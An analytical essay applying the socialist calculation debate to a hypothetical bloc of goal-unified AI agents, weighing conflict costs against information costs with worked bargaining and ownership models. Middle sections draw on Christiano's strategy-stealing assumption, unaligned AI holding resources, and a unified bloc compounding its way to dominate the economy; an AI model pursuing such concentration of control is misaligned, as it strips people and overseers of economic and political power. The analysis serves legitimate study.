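# Dispersed Knowledge and the Limits of Central Coordination in a Bloc of AI Agents with One Goal

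## The question and the planning debate it comes from

A goal-unified bloc is a large set of AI agents that all pursue the same goal, either because they are copies of one system or because they are all loyal to one owner. An example is a million copies of one AI that run a single owner's factories, laboratories and shipping. The natural comparison is with market pluralism, an economy with the same machines, energy and quality of AI, in which many owners with different aims hold these resources and coordinate mainly through prices and contracts. The question is whether the bloc would do better because its members agree, and if so by how much.

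Any economy spends part of its coordination budget on dealing with conflicting interests. A supplier overstates its costs, so the buyer hires an auditor. Both hire lawyers to write down what happens if either cheats, and a salaried manager does as little work as possible. These are conflict costs, the losses that arise because the parties want different things. Agents with one goal do not incur them, but they still incur information costs, the losses from moving, processing and acting on scattered information. Copies of the same AI agent tend to draw the same conclusions from the same facts, but they start with different facts. For example, one copy at a port may notice that a crane is about to fail, while another copy, planning next week's deliveries two thousand kilometres away, does not know about it.

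A bloc can scrap contracts, audits and courts and keep the savings if these institutions exist mostly to contain conflict. But if prices and rival firms exist mostly to cope with scattered knowledge, the bloc may have to rebuild them internally and would then lose much of the savings.

Economists debated a closely related question in the socialist calculation debate: whether a state that owned every factory and mine could use them sensibly. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) trace the debate from 1920 to the present. Critics of planning sometimes argued that it would fail because of lazy workers and self-serving officials. Their more interesting arguments assumed a loyal population and claimed that planning would still fail, so those arguments apply rather well to a bloc of AI agents with one goal.

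### Mises and the missing prices

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), which distinguished consumer goods from goods used to make other goods. Under socialism people can still trade their rations, even using money, and if one cigar trades for five cigarettes, the planners learn something about what people want. But steel mills and locomotives are never traded, because the state owns them all. Mises argued that without exchange they have no money prices, and that without money prices nobody can work out whether a given use of them is worth its cost.

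Mises gives the example of a new railway. The line would make some transport cheaper, but it would use up labour, iron, coal and machinery. Planners can list these amounts, but they cannot add them up or compare the total with the savings without a common unit. Labour time does not work as that unit. Mises imagines two products that each take ten hours of work in total, but the first uses two units of a scarce raw material and the second uses one. Counting only hours would miss this difference. A bloc of AI agents that measured everything in hours of computing would make the same mistake.

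Mises considered two ways a socialist state might solve this problem. The first was to keep separate accounts for each branch, as large companies already do. He answered that a company's branch accounts are only as reliable as the market prices it takes from outside. The second was to let the state's coal syndicate sell to its iron syndicate. He answered that no price can form unless each syndicate owns what it trades, and that a system with such ownership is no longer socialist.

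Mises also granted, for the sake of argument, that everyone in the socialist state would work as hard as they did under competition. He argued that the state still could not measure what their work achieved, so the problem of calculation would remain. The bloc meets this assumption almost by definition, because its agents share one goal. Mises also conceded that a household could manage without money prices, because one person can survey all of it, and that in principle an economy in which nothing ever changed could do so too. His case therefore depends on size and change. It also depends on the claim that a usable price needs two owners, which he asserts more than he argues for it. If a planner could compute a number that did the job of a price, it could solve the railway problem without anyone owning the iron.

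### The equations and the data

The Italian economist Enrico Barone had shown in 1908 that such numbers exist in theory. He described a collectivist economy by a system of equations whose solution would give a value for every good, though he thought nobody could solve it in practice. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek set out the practical difficulties in his contributions to *Collectivist Economic Planning* (1935), a collection he edited that also included essays by Pierson, Mises and others. He complained that for decades people had asked whether a socialist government could get its plans carried out, but hardly ever whether the plans would achieve their purpose if everyone followed them.

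The planners would first need separate data on the condition, location and transport cost of almost every machine, building and batch of goods, because two machines of the same model are not the same resource if one is worn or in the wrong town. They would then have to use the data to solve a system of equations. Hayek estimated that an advanced society has at least hundreds of thousands of commodities, so each decision would require solving that many simultaneous equations, more than anyone could work through in a lifetime with the methods of 1935. This second objection is weaker now, because solving a few hundred thousand equations is no longer a large computation.

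Another part of Hayek's argument applies only partly to AIs that can be copied. Hayek wrote that much of the knowledge used in production does not exist in ready-made form. It consists of a way of thinking that lets an engineer find a new solution when circumstances change, and he thought it absurd to imagine that a central authority could possess it. Copying an AI does roughly what he found absurd, because it gives every site the same ability to find solutions, but it does not supply knowledge of the circumstances at each site.

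Hayek's closest discussion of a case like the bloc is his reply to Maurice Dobb, a British Marxist economist who had suggested that planning would become workable if the state stopped catering to consumers' choices. Hayek imagined a dictator who ranks all needs according to his own preferences. Such a ruler no longer has to find out what people prefer or merge their preferences into one scale. But machines still break down, the weather still changes, and mineral deposits still run out, and each time he has to rework his plans. Hayek judged that a single scale of ends removes only a small part of the difficulty. He did not measure how small, and the whole question about the bloc could be restated as how large that part is.

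### Lange, Lerner and prices by trial and error

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied to the critics in 1936 in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*. He relied on a distinction between two senses of price, which Feiwel (1978) restates in *Price reform and inflation in Soviet-type economies*. A price can be the ratio at which two goods exchange on a market or, more broadly, the terms on which alternatives are open to someone who has to choose. Allocating resources requires only the broad kind, which planners can have without a market. An internal price is a number of this broad kind that an organisation uses to signal how scarce a resource is, whether or not anyone owns the resource or keeps a profit.

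In Lange's scheme, planners find their internal prices by trial and error. Consumers buy what they like in ordinary shops. A central planning board announces a price for every input, and the managers of state enterprises treat these prices as fixed and choose the cheapest way to produce. The board raises the price of steel if enterprises ask for more than there is, and lowers it if steel piles up. Nobody has to write down Barone's equations, because repeated adjustments lead to the solution. Lange jokingly proposed that the socialist state put up a statue of Mises for raising the problem.

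Abba Lerner, an economist at the London School of Economics and broadly on Lange's side, thought Lange had copied the market too closely. In Lange's scheme enterprises minimise average cost, and output settles where price equals that average. Lerner (1936), in *A Note on Socialist Economics*, objected that this is a by-product of perfect competition and that what matters is marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Say a plant with idle equipment has an average cost of 10 but could make one more unit for 4, and someone would pay 6 for it. Lerner's rule would have the plant make the unit, while Lange's would leave the equipment idle. Lerner reduced the instructions to two: produce at the least total cost, and keep expanding as long as price covers marginal cost, even if the enterprise then takes in less than it spends overall.

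A private firm that followed the second instruction under those conditions would eventually go bankrupt. A bloc can follow it indefinitely because its units don't need to make a profit to survive. This advantage comes from common ownership, not from honesty or effort, but it depends on the unit knowing its own marginal cost.

Hayek had doubted trial and error even before Lange published. He argued in the volume by Pierson and colleagues that a change in one price calls for changes in hundreds of others, and that a board would have to make such changes as often as markets do, every day and every hour. After Lange's essay, he also asked what would motivate the managers, who would stop them from cheating, and how many inspectors it would take to check their sums, as Jacek Kochanowicz summarises in his introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises. This second objection is serious for a ministry but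 has little force against the bloc, whose managers want what the board wants, so the bloc is the most favourable case that Lange's scheme could have. Many economists thought the scheme had won the debate even without managers who shared the board's goals. According to an unsympathetic account in Mises Daily, Columbia University was teaching Lange's answer as settled doctrine by the end of the Second World War.

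### Hayek on knowledge

By then Hayek had changed his argument. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever has the data on resources, techniques and preferences that the problem of finding the best plan usually takes as given. Those data exist as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the heads of separate people. His examples were ordinary ones, such as a machine that stands idle on certain days, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and a tramp steamer about to sail half empty. Economists now use the term "local knowledge" for facts of a particular time and place that whoever is on the spot knows first, though Hayek never used the term himself, as Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* points out. Such facts are lost in the statistics that reach headquarters, because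 statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on exactly those differences.

So the person on the spot should decide. But that person knows little about the rest of the economy, and Hayek used tin to show how prices supply the missing information. Suppose a new use for tin appears, or a tin mine closes. The few buyers who know about it bid for the remaining supply, and the price rises. Every other user now economises on tin, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes become more expensive too, and their users adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though almost none of them knows or needs to know whether the cause was a new use or a closed mine.

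Hayek's text supports a narrower conclusion than the common reading, which takes it as proof that only a market of separate owners will work. He wrote that even one controlling mind with all the data would have to attach a numerical index to each scarce resource, since it could not rethink the entire economy at every small change. This index is an internal price, and Lange agrees with Hayek that planners need one. Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot does not require those people to have different aims, so a million copies of an AI can make such decisions too. He did want prices to supply inducements as well as information, but agents that already share a goal need only the information. The claim that the numbers will be wrong unless separate owners bid for the goods comes from Mises, and it has to be defended separately.

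### Four problems in one dispute

The two sides often failed to address each other's arguments because they were debating four problems at once. The first is motivation, which means getting people to work, report honestly and follow the plan. The second is communication, which means bringing local knowledge to whoever decides, or giving the decider enough knowledge of everything else. The third is computation, which means turning all those facts into a plan before the facts change. The fourth is discovery, which means finding out what nobody yet knows, such as a cheaper process or a product that people turn out to want. Hayek touched on discovery in 1935, and later Austrian economists made it central to their case.

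All agents in the bloc share one goal by definition, so motivating them to pursue it is not a problem. A real developer might produce many agents that secretly pursue something else, but those agents would not belong to the bloc.

A shared goal does less for communication. When a factory's agent in the bloc asks for more tin, headquarters can believe it without checking. But ten thousand other agents are asking for tin just as honestly, and someone or something still has to establish which of them can best do without it. Honesty also doesn't help with tacit knowledge, which its holder can use but cannot fully put into words. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have argued that AI can bring much local knowledge to the centre, but that benefit would come from the technology rather than the shared goal, and separate owners can buy the same technology.

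Once the facts have been collected, computing a plan is just as hard for planners who agree as for planners who do not. Agreement might even hinder discovery. Separate owners try different things because they disagree about what will work, whereas a million copies of one system may all overlook the same thing. It is an open question whether a bloc can produce that variety on purpose, even if its agents agree on the goal.

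### Why the size of the advantage matters

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world in which humans control 99 per cent of resources and unaligned AI, whose aims humans do not share, controls the other 1 per cent. Drawing on an argument by Jessica Taylor, he supposed that the humans form 99 equal groups, each as effective at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans together keep about 99 per cent. The strategy-stealing assumption is that, in practice, owners with human-centred aims can keep their share by copying whatever strategy works for others.

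Rivals can copy better chips, better software or a clever investment plan. They can also match unity on a small scale, since each of the 99 groups could run its own loyal copies. But they cannot match the bloc this way when it is much larger than any one of them. If a bloc holds 30 per cent and seventy owners hold 1 per cent each, no single owner can do what the bloc can. The seventy could act together only through contracts and bargaining, which bring back the losses from conflict that the bloc avoids. A divided coalition therefore could not copy an advantage that came purely from unity of goal.

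How much that matters depends on whether the advantage compounds. Suppose a bloc and a coalition start with equal resources. If unity gives the bloc a one-time 2 per cent gain in productivity, their shares of the total barely change. If unity lets the bloc grow at 12 per cent a year while the coalition grows at 10, the bloc holds about 71 per cent of the total after fifty years.

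## The case that a shared goal removes most costs of coordination

Many companies become more efficient as they grow, because they spread fixed costs over more sales, but none grows until it owns everything. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) attributed this to coordination costs, which rise faster than the number of people coordinating and at some size cancel the savings. Dai then imagined a company whose workers are all AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AIs that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) and all try to do what the chief executive wants. Dai thought that almost all internal coordination costs come from differences in values, so this company would avoid almost all of them and could keep growing. Looking only at output, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy, and expected some governments to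 nationalise their industries to get this advantage before others did.

In the comments, Dai warned about this kind of reasoning, noting that many Western intellectuals also relied on theory when they expected central planning to beat markets.

An early version of the idea appears in Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which discusses emulations, computer programs that mimic a human brain closely enough to do its work. Shulman called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save a copy of a worker at its most alert, run the copy for an hour, delete it and start a fresh one, which might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. It could also test one copy's loyalty exhaustively and then staff a civil service with copies of it. Shulman extended the argument to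 intelligent programs in general in a talk at Oxford the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which a reader quoted under Dai's post, argues that human organisations lose the benefits of size to bureaucracy and disloyalty, but that the modules of an AI system need not have different preferences from the whole. Bostrom added that an organisation with perfectly loyal parts is better at keeping secrets, since it has no disgruntled employees for rivals to bribe or hire away.

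### What agents with one goal stop paying for

Much of the saving comes from agents being able to believe each other's answers. The seller of a used machine knows whether its bearings are worn, but a buyer cannot find out by asking, because every seller would say they are fine. The buyer therefore offers only what an average machine is worth. Owners of good machines then keep them, the average gets worse, and sales that would have helped both sides never happen. Economists call this the market for lemons. Some sellers pay for proof of quality, such as an expensive certificate, but that uses up resources too. In the bloc, the agent that runs the machine reports that the bearings are worn.

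A salaried manager who does as little work as possible causes a similar loss, an example of the principal-agent problem. The owner, who sees only the accounts, pays for bonuses and auditors, yet the manager still takes less care of the machines than an owner-manager would. An agent in the bloc shares headquarters' goal, so it has the same reason to keep the machines in good repair. Headquarters would still check the agent's work, because a loyal agent can misread a gauge, but its mistakes are easier to find because it doesn't hide them.

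Haggling takes effort even when nobody lies. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by Alt and Shepsle (1990), use the example of De Beers, which supplied more than 80 per cent of the world's diamonds in 1980. Every five weeks it offered each buyer a box of rough stones at a fixed price, sometimes several million pounds. Buyers could inspect the stones but not negotiate, and De Beers stopped inviting those who refused a box. In an ordinary market, each buyer would study every stone to work out how best to cut it, and De Beers would have to study it just as closely to avoid selling too cheaply. If they failed to agree, the next buyer would have to study the stones again. This effort would mostly decide who got the money. It would do little to get stones to the right cutters, since De Beers had already sorted them. De Beers could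 prevent haggling because it dominated the market, whereas agents in a bloc with one goal would have no reason to haggle.

Milgrom and Roberts also use a simple game to show how much bargaining can waste. Two players each demand part of a dollar. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they get nothing. Most people would ask for fifty cents, but most business deals have no such obvious split. Without one, rational and selfish players can waste any amount from nothing to the whole dollar.

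The prospect of later haggling can also distort investment. In the 1920s Fisher Body, which made car bodies, refused to build plants next to the General Motors plants it served. By one well-known account, it feared that General Motors would then force its prices down. A bloc would build the plants wherever they saved the most.

### Two worked examples

One of the savings Dai lists comes from pricing and arises when one monopoly buys from another. Suppose one firm is the only maker of a chip, and another is the only maker of a device that needs one chip. Neither has production costs. Demand for the device is P = 1 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the quantity sold.

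If the chip costs w, the device maker earns (P − w)(1 − P). It earns the most by setting P = (1 + w)/2, and it then sells (1 − w)/2 devices. The chip maker foresees this and picks w = 1/2, which maximises its own earnings of w(1 − w)/2. The device then costs 3/4, and the device maker sells 1/4 of a unit. The chip maker earns 1/8 and the device maker 1/16, for a total of 3/16.

A merged firm would earn P(1 − P), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at P = 1/2. That is a third more than the separate firms' combined profit, and customers also gain because the price drops and sales double. The separate firms did worse because each added a markup and ignored the sales the other lost as a result. If the customers also belong to the bloc, it has no reason to charge them a markup, so the price falls to zero. The total value for producers and customers then rises to 1/2, compared with 7/32 under separate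 firms.

This example somewhat overstates the bloc's advantage. Separate firms can sometimes get the same result as a merger by contract, if the chip maker sells at cost and charges a fixed fee. Competition among several chip makers would also push the price towards cost. Human firms can also merge, but Dai argues that they have to stop merging when their internal coordination costs get too high, whereas companies run by AGIs could continue.

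Private information causes a loss that is harder to fix by contract. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller who owns an object and a buyer who might want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only that its value to the other is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If both were honest, they would trade whenever the buyer valued the object more. This happens half the time, and the average difference in value is then 1/3, so honest trade gains 1/6 on average.

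Selfish traders exaggerate to get a better price. Suppose a buyer and a seller each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. A seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although a trade would have produced a gain of 0.2.

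In general these traders reach a deal only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) gives their average gain as 9/64, which is about 16 per cent less than honest traders would get. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other bargaining procedure does better on average in this example if both sides take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them. To make every worthwhile trade happen, an outsider would have to pay a subsidy of at least 1/6, which is as much as all the trades are worth. Two agents in the bloc who valued the object at 0.4 and 0.6 would report those values and hand it over.

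However, the 16 per cent loss applies to one buyer and one seller who have nobody else to trade with. Kang and Vondrák point out that such losses vanish as the number of traders grows. In the game with the dollar, too, a second supplier competing for the same buyer removes almost all the waste. So a bloc would save little in a market like the one for wheat, and more where two parties depend on each other, as when a power station stands at the mouth of a coal mine. Milgrom and Roberts add an exception that favours the bloc. If a deal involves several goods and needs more than two parties, coordination can break down even at competitive prices.

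The example also assumes that both agents know what the object is worth. In a bloc, its worth is its value to the shared goal, which depends on what all the other agents are doing, so even an honest agent may not know it.

### Copying the market from inside

Even without these costs, a bloc could do badly if its size made it slow or clumsy. The reply is that a bloc can always copy a market by letting its units run as if they were separate firms, and step in only where joint action gains something. Under this policy, called selective intervention, the bloc should never do worse than separate firms would, because it matches them when it leaves its units alone and does better when it steps in.

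The economist Oliver Williamson applied the same reasoning to human firms in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A merged firm could do everything its parts did before the merger, and occasionally more, so Williamson asked why, antitrust law aside, a single firm does not carry out all production.

Williamson had once argued that firms can grow only so large because messages get distorted as they pass through many layers of management. He cited the psychologist F. C. Bartlett, who showed how a drawing of an owl turned into a cat after eighteen people had redrawn it, each from the previous copy. But by 1985 Williamson thought this explanation failed, because headquarters doesn't need messages about decisions that it leaves to the units. He made the same objection to the economist Frank Knight's argument that uncertainty limits how large a business one person can manage. Merging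 two firms does not create more uncertainty, he argued, and the people who made each decision before can go on making it.

The case for the bloc is much stronger if limits on communication and attention cannot explain why human firms stay small. The explanation would then probably be conflicting incentives, which the bloc's agents would not have because they share one goal.

*Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, compares two scenarios. In the first, "firms", a dozen companies each have their own chief executive, board and investors. In the second, "divisions", the same dozen units belong to one company. They keep the same accounts as separate firms would, as far as possible, their managers have the same incentives, and investors can buy shares that track a single division. The company's chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions and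 otherwise leaves them alone. Hanson thought profitability data showed that the largest firms are usually too big and would do better if they split up. He wanted to know why they don't switch to divisions instead.

### Why human firms fail at it

Hanson sorted the possible answers into "can't" and "won't". Either divisions can't reproduce the accounts, investor scrutiny or incentives that separate firms have, or they could but the people at the top prefer not to let them.

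Williamson argued that a firm can't buy a supplier and preserve the former owner's incentives. In his example, the firm keeps the former owner on as manager, with the right to whatever the division earns after costs. But a manager who no longer owns the machines can earn more by running them hard and leaving the repairs to a successor. The parent firm can cheat too, because it now sets the price it pays the division and the rules for counting costs. Both sides can foresee this, and the firm will probably put the manager on a salary, which removes the incentive it wanted to preserve.

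Firms also treat their own units more gently than outsiders. They might drop an outside supplier at the first failure but investigate an internal one and give it a second chance. Managers rarely recommend closing their own departments, so a firm can keep a plant that nobody would build today by replacing its equipment a little at a time.

Milgrom and Roberts thought the main problem was the authority to intervene. A boss with that authority can also use it when intervening doesn't help, and employees will spend time trying to get decisions that suit them. Milgrom and Roberts call the resulting losses influence costs. These include time spent lobbying, bad decisions based on slanted reports, and the inefficiency of any rules the firm adopts to limit lobbying. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, later showed formally that seemingly wasteful,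 rigid rules can be the best response to lobbying.

This problem remains even when the boss is honest and intelligent. Suppose a firm tries to motivate its staff by promising to promote whoever is most productive. When it comes to choose, it will prefer the person best qualified for the new job. The staff foresee this and work on their qualifications instead of their current tasks. The firm would like to bind itself to its promise in advance, but it cannot while it keeps the right to intervene.

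Milgrom and Roberts illustrated their theory with Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate, which bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid its key people large bonuses tied to production, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to apply the same pay standard to everyone. Within a year Houston had lost 34 per cent of its managers and 25 per cent of its exploration staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a distinct unit. Milgrom and Roberts thought the most likely explanation was a mixture of misjudgement at headquarters and envy in other divisions, though we can't tell from one case how common either is.

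They meant the theory to cover socialist planning too. They argued that a central authority with the power to intervene could not limit itself to useful interventions, and so could not simply copy a market.

Hanson found the "won't" answers more plausible. A chief executive who leaves the divisions alone has little to do and should arguably earn less than the people who run them, which few chief executives want. Firms that need active management also pay more for it, so chief executives have a reason to be more active than is good for the firm. The economist Arnold Kling suggested to Hanson that many of them overrate their ability to improve on decentralised decisions.

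### Which of these failures a bloc would share

Most of these problems disappear if everyone has the same goal. A division's agent would not wear out the machines to raise its own income, and headquarters would gain nothing by rigging the division's accounts. Agents would not lobby for promotion or object when another division got more computing power. An agent would recommend closing its own plant if that served the goal, much as Shulman's emulations accept deletion. The bloc does not need to promise rewards in advance, so it loses nothing by keeping the right to change its decisions. Milgrom and Roberts's explanation of why planners cannot copy a market, even if correct, does not apply to this bloc.

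A shared goal does not remove overconfidence. Williamson wrote that managers repeatedly present themselves as able to handle complexity and are repeatedly proved wrong, and he regarded this as a well-intentioned error. A loyal headquarters could make the same error, and if the units are copies of the same system, they may share it and so not object. The bloc might correct the error over time by comparing the results of its past interventions with what happened where it left units alone, since nobody would falsify the figures. But selective intervention guarantees that the bloc does no worse only if the bloc can tell when not to intervene.

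Hanson raised a broader doubt about shared goals in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He wrote that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", because many other factors matter, but he did not list them. For example, suppose two of the bloc's depots hear that a hospital is running out of oxygen. Both want it to get one delivery without wasting a second lorry. If they can't talk in time, both may send a lorry, or each may leave the job to the other. The fact that the agents are copies could make this worse, since they may reason their way to the same choice. A standing rule that the nearest depot goes would solve the problem, but somebody has to think of it beforehand.

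Dai's post counts bad equilibria, situations in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, among the costs that a shared goal removes. That goes too far. Agents with one goal will leave a bad equilibrium once they all know of a better one and know that the others will move too, but sharing a goal does not give them that knowledge.

Hanson also doubted that a large system could easily keep its values shared. Parts that adapt to different local conditions may drift apart in their values, and detecting the drift could take substantial resources. Shulman's remedy was to delete each copy after a short time and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state. But a fresh copy lacks whatever the old one learned on the job. If the agent at a port has spent six months getting to know its cranes, restoring it to its original state throws that knowledge away unless the agent has managed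 to write it down. Shulman suggested saving a new state after a copy has learned what it needs for a task, but that state would also preserve any change in its values. Dai thought that copies of an AGI could probably specialise and still stay loyal. Whoever is right, a fair comparison with separate owners should include the resources and knowledge that a bloc gives up to stay unified.

Hanson's last objection was that property rights, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains Shulman described, with little overhead. If so, separate owners would gain little more by sharing a goal. The worked examples support this for markets with many traders, but much less for parties who can deal only with each other.

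### The exchange between Dai and Shah

In the comments under Dai's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah found the argument quite compelling for human-level AGIs that do what their overseers intend, but objected that it leaves "information asymmetry" in place. Dai replied that economists use the phrase for cases where people with different values can't trust each other's answers, and that copies of one AGI would not have that problem. If Shah meant information costs, Dai granted that they would remain but thought they would be much smaller.

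Shah wasn't sure that a shared goal made coordination costs smaller. In his experience of large companies, the trouble was that the company's plan, to the extent that it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from the company. Explaining such a plan to everyone might take so much effort that even perfectly loyal agents would do best to work without a full picture.

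Dai answered that if workers and managers are loyal, each of Hanson's divisions can run like a separate company, so nobody has to explain the full plan. Shah countered that divisions of one company succeed or fail together, though he guessed that the effect was small. He then became more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than the rest, partly because Dai had found a list of inefficiencies in firms, nearly all of which seemed to come from differences in values. Dai remained somewhat unsure because of Hanson's remark about value matching, and had asked Hanson what the other factors were but got no answer.

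Neither of them had measurements. A list of inefficiencies shows what kinds of cost exist but not how large they are, and people who write about office politics will naturally list political costs. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* takes the opposite view from Dai's. One of its examples is people who make doilies and know that customers exist somewhere, but agreeing on goals wouldn't help the makers and customers find each other.

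Dai's argument that a bloc could operate as separate divisions is stronger than the claim that communication is easy, because it holds even if communication is difficult. But it shows only that a bloc need not do worse than separate firms, not how much better it would do. Divisions that run separately still save on audits, haggling and lawyers when they deal with each other. To gain more than that from joint action, headquarters has to find the opportunities, which requires the information that separate divisions were supposed to make unnecessary.

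Dai's divisions also need efficient prices to charge each other. These were easy to find in the chip example because a chip cost nothing to make. A real division has to know its marginal cost, which depends on the value of all its inputs. A bloc that owns a tenth of the economy can look up many of these values in outside markets. If it owns nearly everything, hardly any outside market remains, which was Mises's objection to relying on branch accounts. The bloc can then copy what separate firms would do only if it can work out the prices itself.

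## The case that AI can bring local knowledge to the centre

A bloc's headquarters could find more chances for joint action, and set better internal prices, if it knew more of what its units know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI will make this possible. They accept Hayek's point that scattered knowledge used to favour local decisions, but they think this advantage depended on limits to how much knowledge could be transmitted and how much one mind could process. In their September 2025 draft they wrote that powerful AI shifts the best place for control, but in the abstract of the published chapter they wrote more cautiously that AI "can shift" it.

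The model describes ordinary firms, in which headquarters and local managers each want money for themselves, so its results need some reworking before they apply to a bloc whose agents share one goal.

### A headquarters and two managers

A hypothetical chain has a headquarters and two cafés, each with its own manager. Headquarters and the two managers first agree who will own the cafés. Each then invests effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as the time a manager spends learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce and bargain over the proceeds.

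Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume the bargain follows the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds on joining the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join. The two managers can't work together without headquarters. If a manager works an extra hour, she receives a third of what the hour adds when all three parties cooperate, a sixth of what it adds when she works only with headquarters, and half of what it adds when she works alone. If headquarters owns her café, the last amount is zero, because on her own she has nowhere to cook.

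Which form of ownership is better depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, is how many times as much an extra hour adds when headquarters directs both cafés together as when it directs just one. Local autonomy α, which lies between 0 and 1, is what the hour adds when the manager runs her café alone, as a fraction of what it adds when she runs it together with headquarters.

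λ might be well above 1 for several reasons. The cafés may share suppliers or deliveries, so a decision in one affects the other. A centre also needs fewer communication links, because ten units need ten links to a headquarters but ninety to each other if each direction counts separately.

### Three results

Let v be what the extra hour adds when the manager works with headquarters and only her own café is available. If headquarters owns both cafés, this part of the bargain brings her λv/6. If she owns her café, it brings her v/6, and her ability to work alone brings another αv/2. Her third of the full partnership's gain is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

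λ > 1 + 3α.

Above that threshold, central ownership yields more in total (Proposition 1). With α = 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so joint direction has to raise the value of an extra hour by more than 60 per cent.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it compares only the managers' incentives. Headquarters invests too, perhaps in forecasting software, and central ownership always strengthens its incentive to do so. Central ownership can therefore still be better at a λ of 1.3 if headquarters' investment matters enough.

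Proposition 2 covers knowledge that only the manager can hold. In this model, a café is worthless without someone who knows its neighbourhood, so owning the other café adds nothing when headquarters works with one manager, and the λ in her share disappears. The comparison is now between v/6 under central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership. Headquarters has the same incentive in both cases, so local ownership is better whenever a manager can achieve anything alone. But if AI can record and transfer the manager's knowledge, headquarters can acquire it together with the café, and Proposition 1 applies again.

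Proposition 3 adds a limit on attention. There are now N similar managers, and headquarters can process only K of their units. Central ownership yields more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten units, α = 0.2 and capacity for five, the threshold is about 2.5. With capacity for all ten, it falls to about 1.24. This is below the 1.6 for two managers because, with more managers, the bargaining rule gives more weight to what each adds together with headquarters, while the weight on working alone stays at a half. This condition is also sufficient but not necessary. It assumes that λ is the same whether headquarters coordinates two units or all of them, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call a strong assumption.

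They expect AI to help the centre in two ways. First, it raises K, because a model can read far more than a person can. By 2025 some models could take in up to a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, or roughly two thousand pages, and look up more in databases. Second, AI makes more knowledge transferable by digitising old records, learning skills from traces of experts at work, and finding patterns that no person had noticed. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive that a certain customer always buys peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, Arkansas, can now find that out from till records.

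### What is left when the managers share the goal

The argument for local ownership in this model depends entirely on managers who invest for private gain. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson presented a simpler version with one manager at a workshop in September 2025. In it, the manager and headquarters each get what they could earn alone, plus half of whatever more they earn by working together. Suppose an extra hour of learning local tastes adds $12 to their joint earnings, and $4 to what the manager could earn alone if she owned the café. As the owner, she gains half of each amount, or $8. If headquarters owns the café, she gains only half of the $12, so she will skip an hour that takes $7 worth of effort even though it would have added $12 to their joint earnings.

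An agent that shares headquarters' goal counts the whole $12, so it puts in the hour whenever that costs less than $12, no matter who owns the café. Headquarters treats its own investments the same way. Proposition 2 therefore gives a bloc no reason to prefer local ownership. The bloc also does better than a chain of owner-managers, who would skip any hour that cost more than $8.

The other thresholds also change. In the first example, λ has to exceed 1.6 because a selfish manager needs compensation for losing the option of working alone. Loyal agents need no compensation, so joint direction is worthwhile at any λ above 1, provided the gain outweighs the burden of communicating. Limited capacity also does less harm. In Proposition 3, a headquarters that owns ten units but can process only five weakens the incentives of the five managers it ignores. A bloc can coordinate five units and let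 the other five run themselves without their agents working any less hard.

However, the model leaves out the loss that Hayek was most concerned about. All parties end up cooperating under either form of ownership, so the business always uses whatever the managers know, and headquarters never orders the wrong stock because it is missing a fact. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig instead reach Hayek's conclusion through the manager's motive to learn things in the first place. Once a shared goal supplies that motive, the model can't be used to estimate how much a bloc would still lose because its knowledge is scattered, which depends on what knowledge can be moved and how quickly.

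### Evidence from shops

Retail offers the clearest cases of headquarters taking over local decisions. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system that used forecasts of customer traffic to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". From 1987 Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite. By 1991 its software was generating restocking orders for each shop, while central managers decided what every shop would carry.

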